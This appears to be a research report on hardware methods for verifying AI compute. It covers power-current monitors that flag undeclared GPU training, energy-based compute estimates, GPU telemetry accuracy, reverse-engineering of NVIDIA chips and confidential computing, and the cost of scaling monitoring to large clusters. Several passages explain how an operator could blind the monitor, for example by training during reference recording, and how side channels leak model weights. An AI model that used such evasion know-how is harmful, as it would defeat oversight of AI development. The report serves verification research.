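Kimpson took the opposite approach and fitted his model only to permitted work. In his scheme, the operator declares what the GPU will run, the inspector records the current while it runs that work, and a program later flags any current that looks different. The scheme needs no examples of prohibited training because the program checks only whether the current matches the declared work. The model also does not have to work on other chips, since the inspector makes the recordings on the chip that she will monitor.

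He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 on several days. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, all with a small language model with 168 million weights. Software cut the recordings into 5-second windows and calculated 25 features for each, adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp.

The model is an isolation forest of 500 trees. Each tree splits the windows at a random value of a randomly chosen feature, and repeats this until the windows are separated from one another. Unusual windows have few near neighbours, so they take fewer splits to isolate. The fewer splits a new window needs on average, the higher its score and the less it resembles the declared work. Kimpson then chose the threshold from separate recordings of decode and idling, so that 5% of those windows would score above it.

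The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training he disguised in five ways. On the test day it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. The 99.9% figure is somewhat less reliable than the other two because he measured it on recordings he had used while developing the method.

Kimpson's continuous monitor scores a new, overlapping window each second and starts an alarm when three of the last five windows are flagged. On the test day, he hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5.1 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188. That count includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. Excluding these, the median delay was 3.0 seconds, about as fast as a rule that needs three flagged windows can react.

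The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was busy for only 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28 minutes of decode, though the test was too short to rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour. The test day included no declared prefill, the kind of inference most like training. The false-alarm rate on a busy server is therefore still largely unknown, and even a low rate per chip would add up across a cluster.

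An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran ordinary scientific calculations that were not in the declaration, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that did the computations for training but discarded every update, so no model was trained. The scores for hidden training, open training and non-AI work all fell in the same narrow range, so an inspector can't use them to distinguish the three.

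### Why the reference recording matters

The method depends on the recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. They have two jobs. Some of them teach the model what declared work looks like, and the rest set the threshold. He tested what happens when one of these parts is incomplete:

| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
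|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idling | Decode, idling | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | 164 of 188 episodes began while an alarm was already on | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idling | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the second row, the model had no recording of an idle chip, so it flagged idling. An inspector would notice this at once, because the alarm would be on almost constantly. The result in the third row is more dangerous because an inspector would see no alarm, just as if the operator were honest. The model still gave idling a high score, but idling was now among the recordings used to set the threshold, so the threshold rose above that score. Hidden training scored lower than idling, so it did not trigger the alarm either.

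Training while the inspector records the reference has the same effect, because the monitor learns to accept it. Kimpson concludes that the inspector must witness the recordings under conditions that prevent the operator from training. The inspector should also test the monitor periodically by running known training work. The working monitor flagged all of this work, while the silent one flagged 0.17%. The test work has to be close to the declared work, since a monitor that catches obvious training can still miss training that looks more like inference.

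A reference from one recording session is not enough either. With a reference from about four minutes of decode, 29% of the decode windows from other days were flagged, compared with 11% of those from the rest of the same run. With a reference spread over several days, only five of 850 decode windows were flagged, each the first in its run. Idling was less stable than decode. Kimpson's recordings of an idle chip may consist mostly of aliased noise, so a different instrument could give different scores and change the threshold.

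The gap between permitted and prohibited work was also narrow. The threshold was 0.629, and the hidden run that looked most like inference scored as low as 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set it, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, always below the hidden run's lowest score.

Classifiers that learn from examples of training also need good recordings of permitted work. A classifier that Kimpson fitted on the same GPU, using labelled examples of training, did nearly as well as his one-sided model. He then fitted two forests to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on his own recordings. One flagged every prefill window as training. The other flagged only 2.4% of them but missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. An inspector could not have predicted from the forests themselves which mistake to expect.

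These results come from one GPU running one small model. A company that serves many models to many customers would have to declare far more kinds of work, and Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow. He also did not test the detector against an operator who knew how it worked and adapted to it.

### Estimating how much computation a chip did

Laws with a compute threshold depend on how large a training run was and whether one took place. Every operation uses energy, so an inspector who knows the energy per operation could estimate the number of operations by dividing the total energy by it.

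One experiment tried this on a computer with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs, a data-centre model from 2017, connected by NVLink. The researcher ran small training jobs with 88 combinations of model size, batch size and other settings, and counted the true number of operations in software. The first estimator used three signals, the GPUs' own power readings, the activity of their memory and the traffic between them:

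C = (E − aM − bN − P₀t) / e

Here C is the number of operations, E is the energy used above the idle level, M is the data moved to and from memory, N is the data sent over NVLink and t is the running time. The constants a and b are the energy per terabyte moved, P₀ is a fixed overhead in watts, and e is the energy per operation. The researcher fitted the constants on two thirds of the jobs, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 200 random splits of the jobs.

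The estimator's median error was 15.1% with both extra signals, memory activity and NVLink traffic. Leaving out NVLink traffic made no difference, and leaving out both reduced the error to 12.9%. The extra signals probably did not help because the power reading already includes the energy spent on moving data. The memory signal is also crude, since it measures how often the memory is active, not how many bytes it moves. With fewer than 60 jobs to fit, the two additional constants also made it easier for the estimator to match chance variations in those jobs.

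A small neural network did better, with a median error of 10.4%. It again used all three signals, plus the running time and ratios between them. The extra signals may therefore contain useful information that such a simple formula can't express, although the network could also have improved by using the power reading more flexibly.

An error of about 10% would be small enough to distinguish a run of 10²⁵ operations from one of 10²⁶. But every job in this test kept the GPUs more than 80% busy and stored its numbers in the same 16-bit format, and the energy per operation depends heavily on the format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation on an A100 at 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of the difference came from the number format, which changed the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it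 by almost a factor of two, because they determine how many bits flip.

Even within one 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule. At those rates, 10²⁶ operations would take between 31 and 61 gigawatt-hours. An inspector who knew only that a company's chips had used 45 gigawatt-hours could not tell whether the company had crossed the Californian threshold.

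Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, studied the same relationship in the other direction, to help engineers predict how much power a training job will need. They did almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU and compared the power with the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that went into useful work. On each GPU, power rose roughly linearly with that share, and a fitted line predicted it with an average error of about 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, no more than the variation between repeated runs.

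The line's slope differed almost fourfold between GPU models, so each model needs its own calibration. The relationship also did not hold when memory was the bottleneck. When the chips processed one sequence at a time, useful arithmetic was below 1.3% of the peak, but they still drew about 60% as much power as they did with 128 sequences. An inspector who estimated computation from power would greatly overestimate it in such a run.

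These results suggest that power can give a good estimate of compute when the inspector knows what the chip was running, but a poor one otherwise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham estimated how much computation an operator could hide. In their worst case, an inspector who measured only power could not rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in its declared format. If she could also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the figure fell to as little as 0.059 times. They intend these as upper limits, so the real amounts may be smaller.

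### How far can the chip's own power reading be trusted?

The V100 estimates and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier rely on the GPU's own power readings. Yang and colleagues examined these readings on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations. For the cards in their own laboratory, they compared the readings with those from an external meter placed between the power supply and the card.

Under a steady load, the power a card reported agreed well with an external meter, apart from a constant factor. On an RTX 3090, for example, reported power was almost perfectly linear in metered power, with a slope slightly different from 1. Yang and colleagues attribute the deviation from 1 to small random differences in the current-sensing resistors, which occur even between cards of the same model. The reading will reliably show that one program draws 10% more power than another on the same card, but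 a 3% difference between two cards may come from the resistors alone. An inspector who estimates compute from power can cancel most of this error by calibrating on the card she will monitor.

According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation now suggests an error of 5%, consistent with Yang and colleagues' measurements. Kimpson, Baker and Graham read that figure as applying only to the Fermi and Kepler generations, which are more than ten years old. They found no published accuracy for the A100's running energy total, and used 5% as a working assumption.

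Timing errors can be larger. Yang and colleagues found the gaps in the A100's readings with a program that switched a GPU between high and low power in cycles of about 100 milliseconds, the interval at which many cards update their reading. A sensor that averaged over the whole interval would give a steady reading halfway between the two levels, as the RTX 3090's did. The A100's reading swung up and down because its sensor covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. The sensors on the GH200, which combines a GPU and a processor in one package, cover even less, with 20 milliseconds for the GPU and 10 for the processor. One of the GH200's two options for reading GPU power also included the processor's power.

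These gaps matter most for short programs. When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary programs once each and used the reported power without correction, their energy figures were wrong by 39% on average. They reduced this to 5% by repeating each program many times, with short pauses so that the measuring window covered a different part of it each time, and by discarding the readings from the start of the run. Van der Vlugt and colleagues point out that such repetition takes extra time and energy, and can make a test less like real use.

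A long training run repeats the same steps, so much of the error should average out. It might not if each step lasted almost exactly a multiple of 100 milliseconds, because the sensor would then keep measuring the same quarter of each step and could miss the short dip during the optimiser update every time. A coil on the supply cable measures continuously, which is one reason to prefer it even when nobody suspects the operator of altering the telemetry.

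Later studies have made similar checks on newer hardware. For 49 workloads, Rahman and Tajdari compared an RTX 5080's power readings with those of a smart plug that measured the whole computer. Enskat and Wiesner report that the chips' readings agreed with wall-power measurements on two of their devices. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes a more precise set-up, in which a calibrated laboratory meter measured all four power supplies of a four-H100 server ten times a second while one GPU trained a network.

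A meter at the wall measures much more than the GPU, however. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) describes a training run on one card of an otherwise idle eight-card server. The card's sensor measured 54.5 kilojoules, while the server's power supplies measured 210.9, almost four times as much. The seven idle cards, the processor and the fans used the rest. When the job started, power rose by 349 watts at the server and by 270 watts on the card, so the job also used about 80 watts that the card's sensor could not measure. On another server, shared by several users, the power supply reading overstated the job's energy about elevenfold, and subtracting the idle power did not correct it while other people's jobs were running.

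## Why is a closed design hard to read even when its signals can be measured?

A program can learn from labelled recordings to recognise AI training without any information about how the chip works. Explaining a signal in more detail requires a model of the chip, because the analyst has to know which circuit was switching at each moment and what data it was handling. For encryption, much of that model is public. AES is a published standard, so an analyst can calculate what a smart card must compute without seeing its program. A commercial AI chip is harder to model because its maker keeps much of the design secret.

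Suppose a chip adds two products, 3 and 4, to a register that starts at zero. If it adds the 3 first, the register goes from 000 to 011 to 111, so two bits flip and then one. If it adds the 4 first, the register goes from 000 to 100 to 111, so one bit flips and then two. If it adds both in a single step, three bits flip at once. The result is 7 each time, but the signal differs. An analyst who assumes the wrong order will predict a high reading where the chip gives a low one, and she would make the same mistake even with a perfect recording.

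### What chip makers leave undocumented

NVIDIA explains how to program its GPUs but publishes little about how they run those programs. In *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores*, Huerta, Abaie Shoushtary and colleagues (2025) point out that academic simulations of GPUs still start from a design that NVIDIA launched in 2006. They worked out parts of the design of a newer generation, Ampere, by writing very short programs and counting the clock cycles each one took.

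One of these programs ran two multiply-and-add instructions in a row, with all but two of their inputs always in even-numbered registers. It took five cycles when the other two inputs came from odd-numbered registers, six when one of them came from an even-numbered register, and seven when both did. These delays fit a design that stores odd and even registers separately and can read only a few numbers from each store at a time.

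They also found that the chip does not check whether the result of an addition is ready before the next instruction uses it. The compiler, which translates a program into instructions, has to write the waiting time into each instruction. When the waiting time was wrong, the program gave a wrong answer. NVIDIA offers no official tool for writing such instructions by hand, so the researchers used a third-party tool and documents that they call "often ambiguous or incomplete". AMD describes the equivalent mechanism in its own manuals.

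A simulator built on these findings still mispredicted running times on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 by 14% on average. For a program of a million cycles, that is about 140,000 cycles, but power analysis requires knowing when a value changes to within a few cycles. An analyst therefore has to find those moments by testing an identical chip.

Other undocumented parts cause different problems:

| Undocumented part | Why an analyst needs it | How outsiders have filled the gap |
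|---|---|---|
| Layout of the chip | To know which circuits a probe picks up | Infrared photographs |
| Scheduling of instructions | To know when a value reaches a register | Timing short programs |
| Arithmetic inside the tensor cores | To predict intermediate values | Modelling only the results that reach the registers |
| NVIDIA's compiled programs for network layers | To know the order in which the chip adds products | Disassembling the programs |
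| Firmware and control registers | To know what the chip does besides running the user's program | Recording exchanges between the drivers and the chip |

### Reconstructing a program before reading its trace

*BarraCUDA* shows how much work a closed design can require before anyone analyzes the signal. NVIDIA supplies its programs for neural-network layers in compiled form, so Horvath and colleagues used a disassembler, which turns a compiled program back into a list of instructions. Every convolution program first prepared 64 registers for running totals, then repeatedly loaded and multiplied inputs and weights, and finally added the biases and applied the ReLU function.

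In the 16-bit version, the chip kept two partial totals and joined them at the end, just before adding the bias. In the 8-bit version, it kept one total and converted it to another number format before adding the bias. An analyst who assumed a single running total would have modelled the 8-bit version correctly and the 16-bit version wrongly.

The researchers could then match the program to the trace and find the stretch that contained the multiplications. The signal dropped almost to zero between the three parts, where the program waits for its threads to catch up with one another. The last part appeared four times in a row because the program handles its registers in four groups.

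The results may not carry over to another network, because NVIDIA's software times several versions of each layer and picks the fastest, and the order of the additions can change with the layer's size, the number format and the chip. Horvath and colleagues consider it feasible but slow for someone without a second device to try every plausible order, though they did not test this.

The secrecy of the programs slowed the researchers but did not protect the weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* cites their work as evidence that closed-source GPU platforms are vulnerable too.

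### Piecing together NVIDIA's confidential computing

Disassembly only works on programs an analyst can obtain. The firmware that controls a GPU runs on small processors inside the chip, where outsiders cannot observe it directly. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University ran into this problem in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), which examined whether confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 protects data travelling between the CPU and the GPU.

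NVIDIA publishes only overviews of the system, and most of its components are closed. The system is also complicated, because NVIDIA added the protections to older software that moves data to the GPU by several routes. The slides for the study describe the method as "Infer the unknown from the known". The researchers added code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers to log the drivers' exchanges with the GPU. The driver that launches a customer's programs is closed, but it uses the OpenSSL encryption library, so they substituted a modified copy of the library to record which keys the driver used. They then compared their logs with NVIDIA's patents, a white paper, a conference talk and an NVIDIA engineer's answer on a web forum.

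These sources sometimes conflicted. In the talk, NVIDIA's speakers said that one of the GPU's internal processors sets up the protected mode and produces the attestation, but the patents describe a different processor doing both jobs. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the work from one to the other as the design evolved, but they could not confirm it.

Gu and colleagues did reconstruct a good deal, including how the GPU checks its firmware when it starts and what the 44 keys that protect its traffic are for. They identified six routes for data and commands and could examine five. On those five, the contents of the traffic were generally either encrypted or signed so that the GPU could detect changes. Some of the accompanying information was neither encrypted nor signed, such as the position of the next command in a queue or the signal that a task has finished. Large transfers also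 took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. Gu and colleagues reported these problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed information as well.

The sixth route matters most to anyone running an AI model because it carries the model's weights, the customer's data and the GPU programs. It runs through the closed driver, and the researchers saw which keys the driver fetched but not what it did with them. They therefore list the route's security as unknown and label their description of it as speculation.

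The GPU's control registers, which are addresses through which the host computer can read and change the chip's settings, were also hard to interpret because NVIDIA does not publish a full list. The researchers read all 4.2 million addresses in the main block. In normal mode, about 333,000 of them returned a number. In protected mode, only 1,042 did, and almost all the rest returned zero. Protected mode therefore hides nearly everything the host can read in normal mode, but outsiders do not know what most of the remaining registers do or whether exposing them is safe.

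Some of these findings will not apply to later chips. The study tested a single H100, and NVIDIA did not encrypt traffic between GPUs on that generation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell encrypts this traffic. The open drivers also suggest that Blackwell can start its internal processors differently, so researchers would have to repeat part of the work.

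### A processor with every signal available

Unlike Gu and colleagues, who were missing signals, Jonas and Kording (2017) had every signal from the chip they studied. Their paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether standard methods of analysis could explain those signals. Many neuroscientists hope that larger recordings of the brain will show how it works, so Jonas and Kording checked the methods they would use on such recordings against a chip that engineers already understand completely.

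The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple I. An earlier project, Visual6502, had photographed its silicon, traced the connections of all 3,510 transistors and built a simulator. Jonas and Kording worked entirely in this simulator, although an article in Communications of the ACM states that they opened a chip and attached connections to it. The simulator gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, without noise, while the processor started the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

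| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups that store data, invert signals or control certain registers | How the groups work together to run a program |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 transistors that every game needed, and 186 that only one game needed | What any of them does |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that followed brightness closely | The real function of those transistors, which do not directly control brightness |
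| Averaging activity over a region of the chip | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The flow of information, since the rhythms are by-products |
| Testing whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | Some real connections, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic | The accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall* |
| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns | The clock, and the switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip carries out an instruction |

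The 186 transistors do simple jobs such as adding bits, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of them were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. The other two games presumably didn't depend on those circuits while starting. The six patterns look more successful, but Jonas and Kording could interpret them only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

They suggest that better theories would have helped most. If they had known that processors contain adders, for example, they could have searched for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the study had enough data but no prior theory of which structures do what.

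Many of the objections concern the comparison with brains and do not affect what the experiment implies about chips. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the work "provocative, but misleading", because brains change as they learn and can often compensate for damage. When Jonas presented it at a workshop, some of the audience told him he was attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, largely agreed with the paper.

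Other replies do apply to chips. Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure does not mean a whole field would fail if it had decades to develop specialised tools. NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* proposes a different approach, in which an experimenter sets the inputs of a single transistor and observes its output, then does the same with small groups until she recognises logic gates, and later with whole adders. With the wiring diagram, she might recover the full design. Huerta and colleagues similarly worked from the outside, feeding a GPU a few chosen instructions at a time.

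Physical analysts already work more like this than like Jonas and Kording. They know that the chip does binary arithmetic and roughly what a neural network calculates, and they can often choose the inputs. So although the experiment shows that even a perfect recording is not enough without a hypothesis to test, it does not show that a closed chip is impossible to understand. The simulation had no noise and covered the whole chip, so it does not indicate how well a real probe would perform. An H100 also has about 23 million times as many transistors as the 6502.

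### Should chip designs be open?

Chip makers have commercial reasons for secrecy, because designs are expensive to develop and competitors could copy them. They also argue that detailed documentation would help attackers. This is partly true, since published programs would have made the work easier for Horvath and colleagues, and would help anyone trying to steal a model's weights.

Security researchers usually reply with a principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. AES meets this standard. Published designs can still have weaknesses, and TEE.fail exploited one in a memory encryption method that Intel had documented. But because the method was public, researchers could explain exactly why repeated blocks leak, and customers could have known about the limitation in advance. Nobody outside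 NVIDIA can assess the closed route in its confidential computing in the same way.

Secrecy also hinders people trying to improve security. Gu and colleagues give the example of Graviton, a 2018 proposal for protecting data on GPUs. It required changing a part of the GPU that only NVIDIA can change, so the designers could test it only by emulation.

Some chip designs are open, mostly those of small chips. Anyone can download the circuit design of Ibex, the processor that Dorschel and colleagues altered in their trojan study, or of OpenTitan, a security chip built around it. In 2017, NVIDIA published the design of NVDLA, a small accelerator for running neural networks. An open instruction set is a much weaker form of openness. The processors that control security inside the H100 use RISC-V, which anyone may use without a licence, but their firmware is closed. Even when a design is published,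 checking that the factory built it faithfully takes the kind of layout imaging that destroys the chip.

A manufacturer can also show its design to selected evaluators in confidence. Smart-card makers do this under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme in which approved laboratories receive design documents and then try to break the chip. Google's security teams reviewed AMD's security processor in 2022 and Intel's TDX in 2023 with the manufacturers' cooperation, and both reviews found flaws. But Google is a large customer of both companies, and an outsider with less influence might not get the same access. Everyone else has to trust the evaluators' account without seeing the material behind it.

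Some registers stay readable in protected mode. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what these registers do and why the host computer needs them, which is much less than asking it to publish the design.

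## What stops these measurements from covering a whole AI cluster?

Researchers have taken most of these measurements on one chip at a time, while the largest AI site now holds more than half a million GPUs. Recording all of them in fine detail would take millions of probes and produce more data than anyone could store. A single meter can cheaply cover a whole building, but its readings show at most the broad pattern of the computing inside.

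### From one chip to a whole site

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, a study from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, describes how the laboratory's own machine is organized. Each node is a complete computer with four H100 GPUs and two ordinary processors. A metal case called a chassis usually holds one node, a rack holds about 8 to 12 chassis, and a hall holds many racks. The building also contains transformers, backup power and cooling. The processors and GPUs in a node consume up to about 3.5 kW, so those in a rack of 12 nodes can consume about 42 kW.

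*Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used nodes of eight GPUs, with NVLink connecting the GPUs inside each node and a slower network connecting the nodes. NVIDIA's Blackwell racks extend NVLink to 72 GPUs, four in each of 18 trays, so the rack works like one large node. Such a rack also needs far more power than an eight-GPU node. A SpaceX stock-market filing, quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, gives about 210 MW for 110,000 Blackwell GPUs. That is 1.9 kW per GPU, including its share of the server, or about 137 kW for 72 GPUs.

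Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed these as the five largest by the power available to their computers:

| Site | Owner | Power for computers | Computing capacity, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
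| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Epoch AI counts each Blackwell GPU at Colossus 2 as about 2.5 H100s, so its figure corresponds to about 580,000 GPUs, or about 8,000 racks of 72. This is close to the count in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, which in September put the number operating there at 550,000. The 660,000 additional GPUs are Musk's target.

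All these sizes are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures describe capacity, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of that. A site may run many separate jobs, so its size does not show how large any one training run is. But any method of measurement has to keep up with rapid growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

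### How much data would a full recording produce?

The oscilloscope that Horvath and colleagues used for close-range work took 20 billion samples a second. At one byte per sample, one probe produces 20 GB a second, or 72 TB an hour. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin GPUs would need 22.4 million probes to have one for each of the 224 multiprocessors in every GPU, and those probes would produce 1.6 billion TB an hour.

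Recording the traffic between chips would give the actual bits, but the volumes are also enormous. At the peak speeds that NVIDIA publishes, a single rack of 72 GPUs moves this much:

| Traffic in one rack | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPU links, per second | 130 TB | 259 TB |
| GPU links, per hour | 468 PB | 933 PB |
| GPU memory, per second | 576 TB | 1,584 TB |
| GPU memory, per hour | 2,070 PB | 5,700 PB |

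At peak speed, an hour of traffic on the Blackwell rack's GPU links would fill 15,600 hard disks of 30 TB each, and an hour of the Rubin rack's memory traffic would fill 190,000. Real programs rarely reach peak speed, but even a tenth of that data would be impractical to store.

Much less data travels between nodes than within them. At the National Laboratory of the Rockies, each H100 has a 900 GB/s connection to the other GPUs in its node, while the network between two nodes carries 50 GB/s at most. Recording the network is therefore much more feasible, but it misses everything that stays inside a node.

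An observer with a narrow question can also discard most of the raw signal. The current probe that Kimpson used produced about 1.4 GB an hour, which his software reduced to 25 numbers for each five-second window. If each number takes four bytes and a new window starts every second, the reduced data from 100,000 GPUs comes to 36 GB an hour, which fits on a memory stick. An inspector would still want to keep some of the raw recording for a while to examine after an alarm, and one hour of it from 100,000 GPUs would be 144 TB.

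### Detail against reach

The measurements that show the most about a computation cover the least hardware:

| Measurement | Readings per second | What one sensor covers | Data per hour from 100,000 GPUs | What researchers have learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-field probe (Horvath and colleagues) | 20 billion | Part of one chip | 1.6 million PB, with 224 probes per GPU | Some weights of small networks |
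| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 10 million | One GPU | 7.2 PB | Whether the GPU is training |
| Current probe (Kimpson) | 199,808 | One GPU | 144 TB | Whether the GPU does only declared work |
| Telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1 | One GPU, through its built-in sensors | 13 GB | Whether the GPU is training |
| Building meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | 20 | A whole site | Under 1 MB | Whether one large training run is under way, in simulation |

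The volumes below the first row assume two bytes per reading, or four for each of the nine telemetry values.

The extra detail adds little when determining whether a chip is training. Gargiulo and Kulp first tried 100 million readings a second and found hardly any signal above 1 MHz, so they recorded their main dataset at 10 million, which was still much faster than their classifier needed. Telemetry has the best combination of detail and reach because every GPU already contains the sensors, but the operator can falsify it.

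How much of a cluster an observer has to measure also depends on her purpose. When a company serves a model to many users, it runs copies of the same weights on many groups of GPUs, so someone trying to steal the weights needs access to only one group. An inspector looking for undeclared work has to measure every GPU, since the work could be running on any of them.

### False alarms at 100,000 GPUs

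Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would raise about 11,000 alarms an hour (100,000 / 8.8), even if the operator ran nothing undeclared. If each alarm took ten minutes to investigate, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be working at all times.

But one alarm is very weak evidence about a rate. Suppose that alarms arrive independently, and that a monitor raises μ of them on average in 8.8 hours. The chance of getting at most one in a particular test is then

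P = e^(−μ)(1 + μ)

A monitor that averaged about 4.7 alarms per test could still have done as well as Kimpson's or better in one test out of 20. A monitor that averaged only 0.05 alarms would raise at least one in 5% of tests. These two averages give a plausible range of about 600 to 54,000 alarms an hour for 100,000 GPUs.

The uncertainty is even greater for busy GPUs because the test included so little busy time. It could not rule out a rate of 6.3 alarms an hour per GPU, which would mean 630,000 an hour across 100,000 busy GPUs.

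Longer tests would narrow the range. If a monitor raises no alarm in T hours, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/T. To show that a monitor raises less than one false alarm per GPU per year, a tester would need three GPU-years of recordings without an alarm, which 1,100 GPUs could supply in a day. At one alarm per GPU per year, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would still produce about 11 an hour, which a small team could handle.

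Combining evidence before raising an alarm also helps. Kimpson and colleagues did this for a simulated building meter, whose recording they divided into five-minute windows. A day has 288 windows. If each has a 1% chance of a false flag, there is almost a 95% chance of at least one false flag a day. Instead of reacting to single windows, their method multiplies the evidence from all of them. For each window, it calculates p, roughly the share of 5,000 training-free windows that look at least as much like training, and converts it to

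e = 1 / (2√p)

A window with p = 0.01 gives e = 5, and an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 gives e = 0.7. Without training, e averages exactly 1, so the running product of all the e values also averages 1. Because the product is never negative, it then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever exceeding 1,000, however long the observer watches. The method therefore raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without training, it raised three alarms. Obvious training triggers an alarm quickly, because the smallest possible p gives e = 35 and two such windows in a row are enough.

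An inspector can also combine alarms across GPUs, because a large training run uses thousands of them at once. For example, she could react only when at least five of the 72 GPUs in a rack raise an alarm within the same minute. If false alarms are independent and each GPU raises one every 8.8 hours on average, this would happen by chance about once every 40 hours across all 1,400 racks, compared with 11,000 individual false alarms an hour.

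The rule would miss a run that used only four GPUs in each rack, which across 1,400 racks would still be 5,600 GPUs. An H200 performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit formats, so 5,600 of them could in theory complete 10²⁶ operations in about seven months. A count across the whole site would reveal such a run. False alarms would average about 190 a minute, normally varying by about 14, and the run would add thousands.

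However, false alarms on real GPUs would not be independent. A software update could change the signal on every GPU on the same day, and a cooling fault could affect a whole row. Go and colleagues found that GPUs of the same model heat up and slow down differently depending on where they sit. In one case, a power failure in a node made its GPUs run more than four times slower. Events like these would set off many monitors at once, so a rule that counts simultaneous alarms would falsely flag a large hidden job.

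The differences between GPUs also make it risky to use one chip's reference recordings for another. Kimpson's reference took about 1.4 hours of declared work on the chip he monitored. Repeating that on 100,000 GPUs would use 144,000 GPU-hours, a small share of a site's capacity. But an inspector would have to make sure no training ran on any of those GPUs during the recordings.

### Who can reach the hardware?

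A cluster's owner can open any machine, but fitting instruments would be slow and expensive. In a Blackwell rack, a cold plate, which is a metal block with liquid flowing through it, presses directly on each GPU package, where a near-field probe or an infrared camera would have to go. Without the plate, a chip that consumes a kilowatt overheats within seconds. The GPU's memory is inside the same package, so there is no slot for an interposer.

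Current is also harder to measure in a rack. Kimpson used an H200 plug-in card with its own power cable, and even there the probe missed the current the card drew through its slot. The trays in a Blackwell rack draw power from one metal bar at the back, so a sensor where a tray connects would record the combined current of four GPUs and two CPUs. Kimpson did not test a probe on several GPUs at once. A sensor for each GPU would have to fit inside the tray. The tray gets its power, coolant and GPU links from the rack, so a technician cannot simply pull it out and measure it while it works.

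Installing those sensors on 100,000 GPUs, at 20 minutes each, would take 33,000 hours of labour, or about 17 years for one technician. The machines would also have to stop. Epoch AI estimated in June that Colossus 2, which then had about 440,000 GPUs, cost $35.8 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $800,000 for every hour the whole site is idle, not counting lost revenue. Stopping one rack costs only about $130 an hour on the same basis, but if the rack is part of a training run, every other GPU in the run has to wait until the software restarts it without that rack. Opening sealed parts may also void the manufacturer's warranty.

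**A tenant** rents the computers and uses them over a network. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, for example, use GPUs at Colossus 2 that belong to SpaceXAI. A tenant can choose what its programs do, time them and read whatever telemetry the owner makes available. It has no right to attach a probe, and it cannot normally see what other tenants are running. To protect its model from measurement by the owner, it has to rely on the contract and confidential computing.

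An outsider has to measure from beyond the fence, where distance and shielding weaken the signal and emissions from many similar machines mix with it. The antenna experiment on Llama used 2 million traces from one GPU running alone. If 71 similar GPUs ran beside the target and each added as much noise as was already present, the correlation would fall by a factor of √72, so the same result would take 72 times as many traces, or 144 million.

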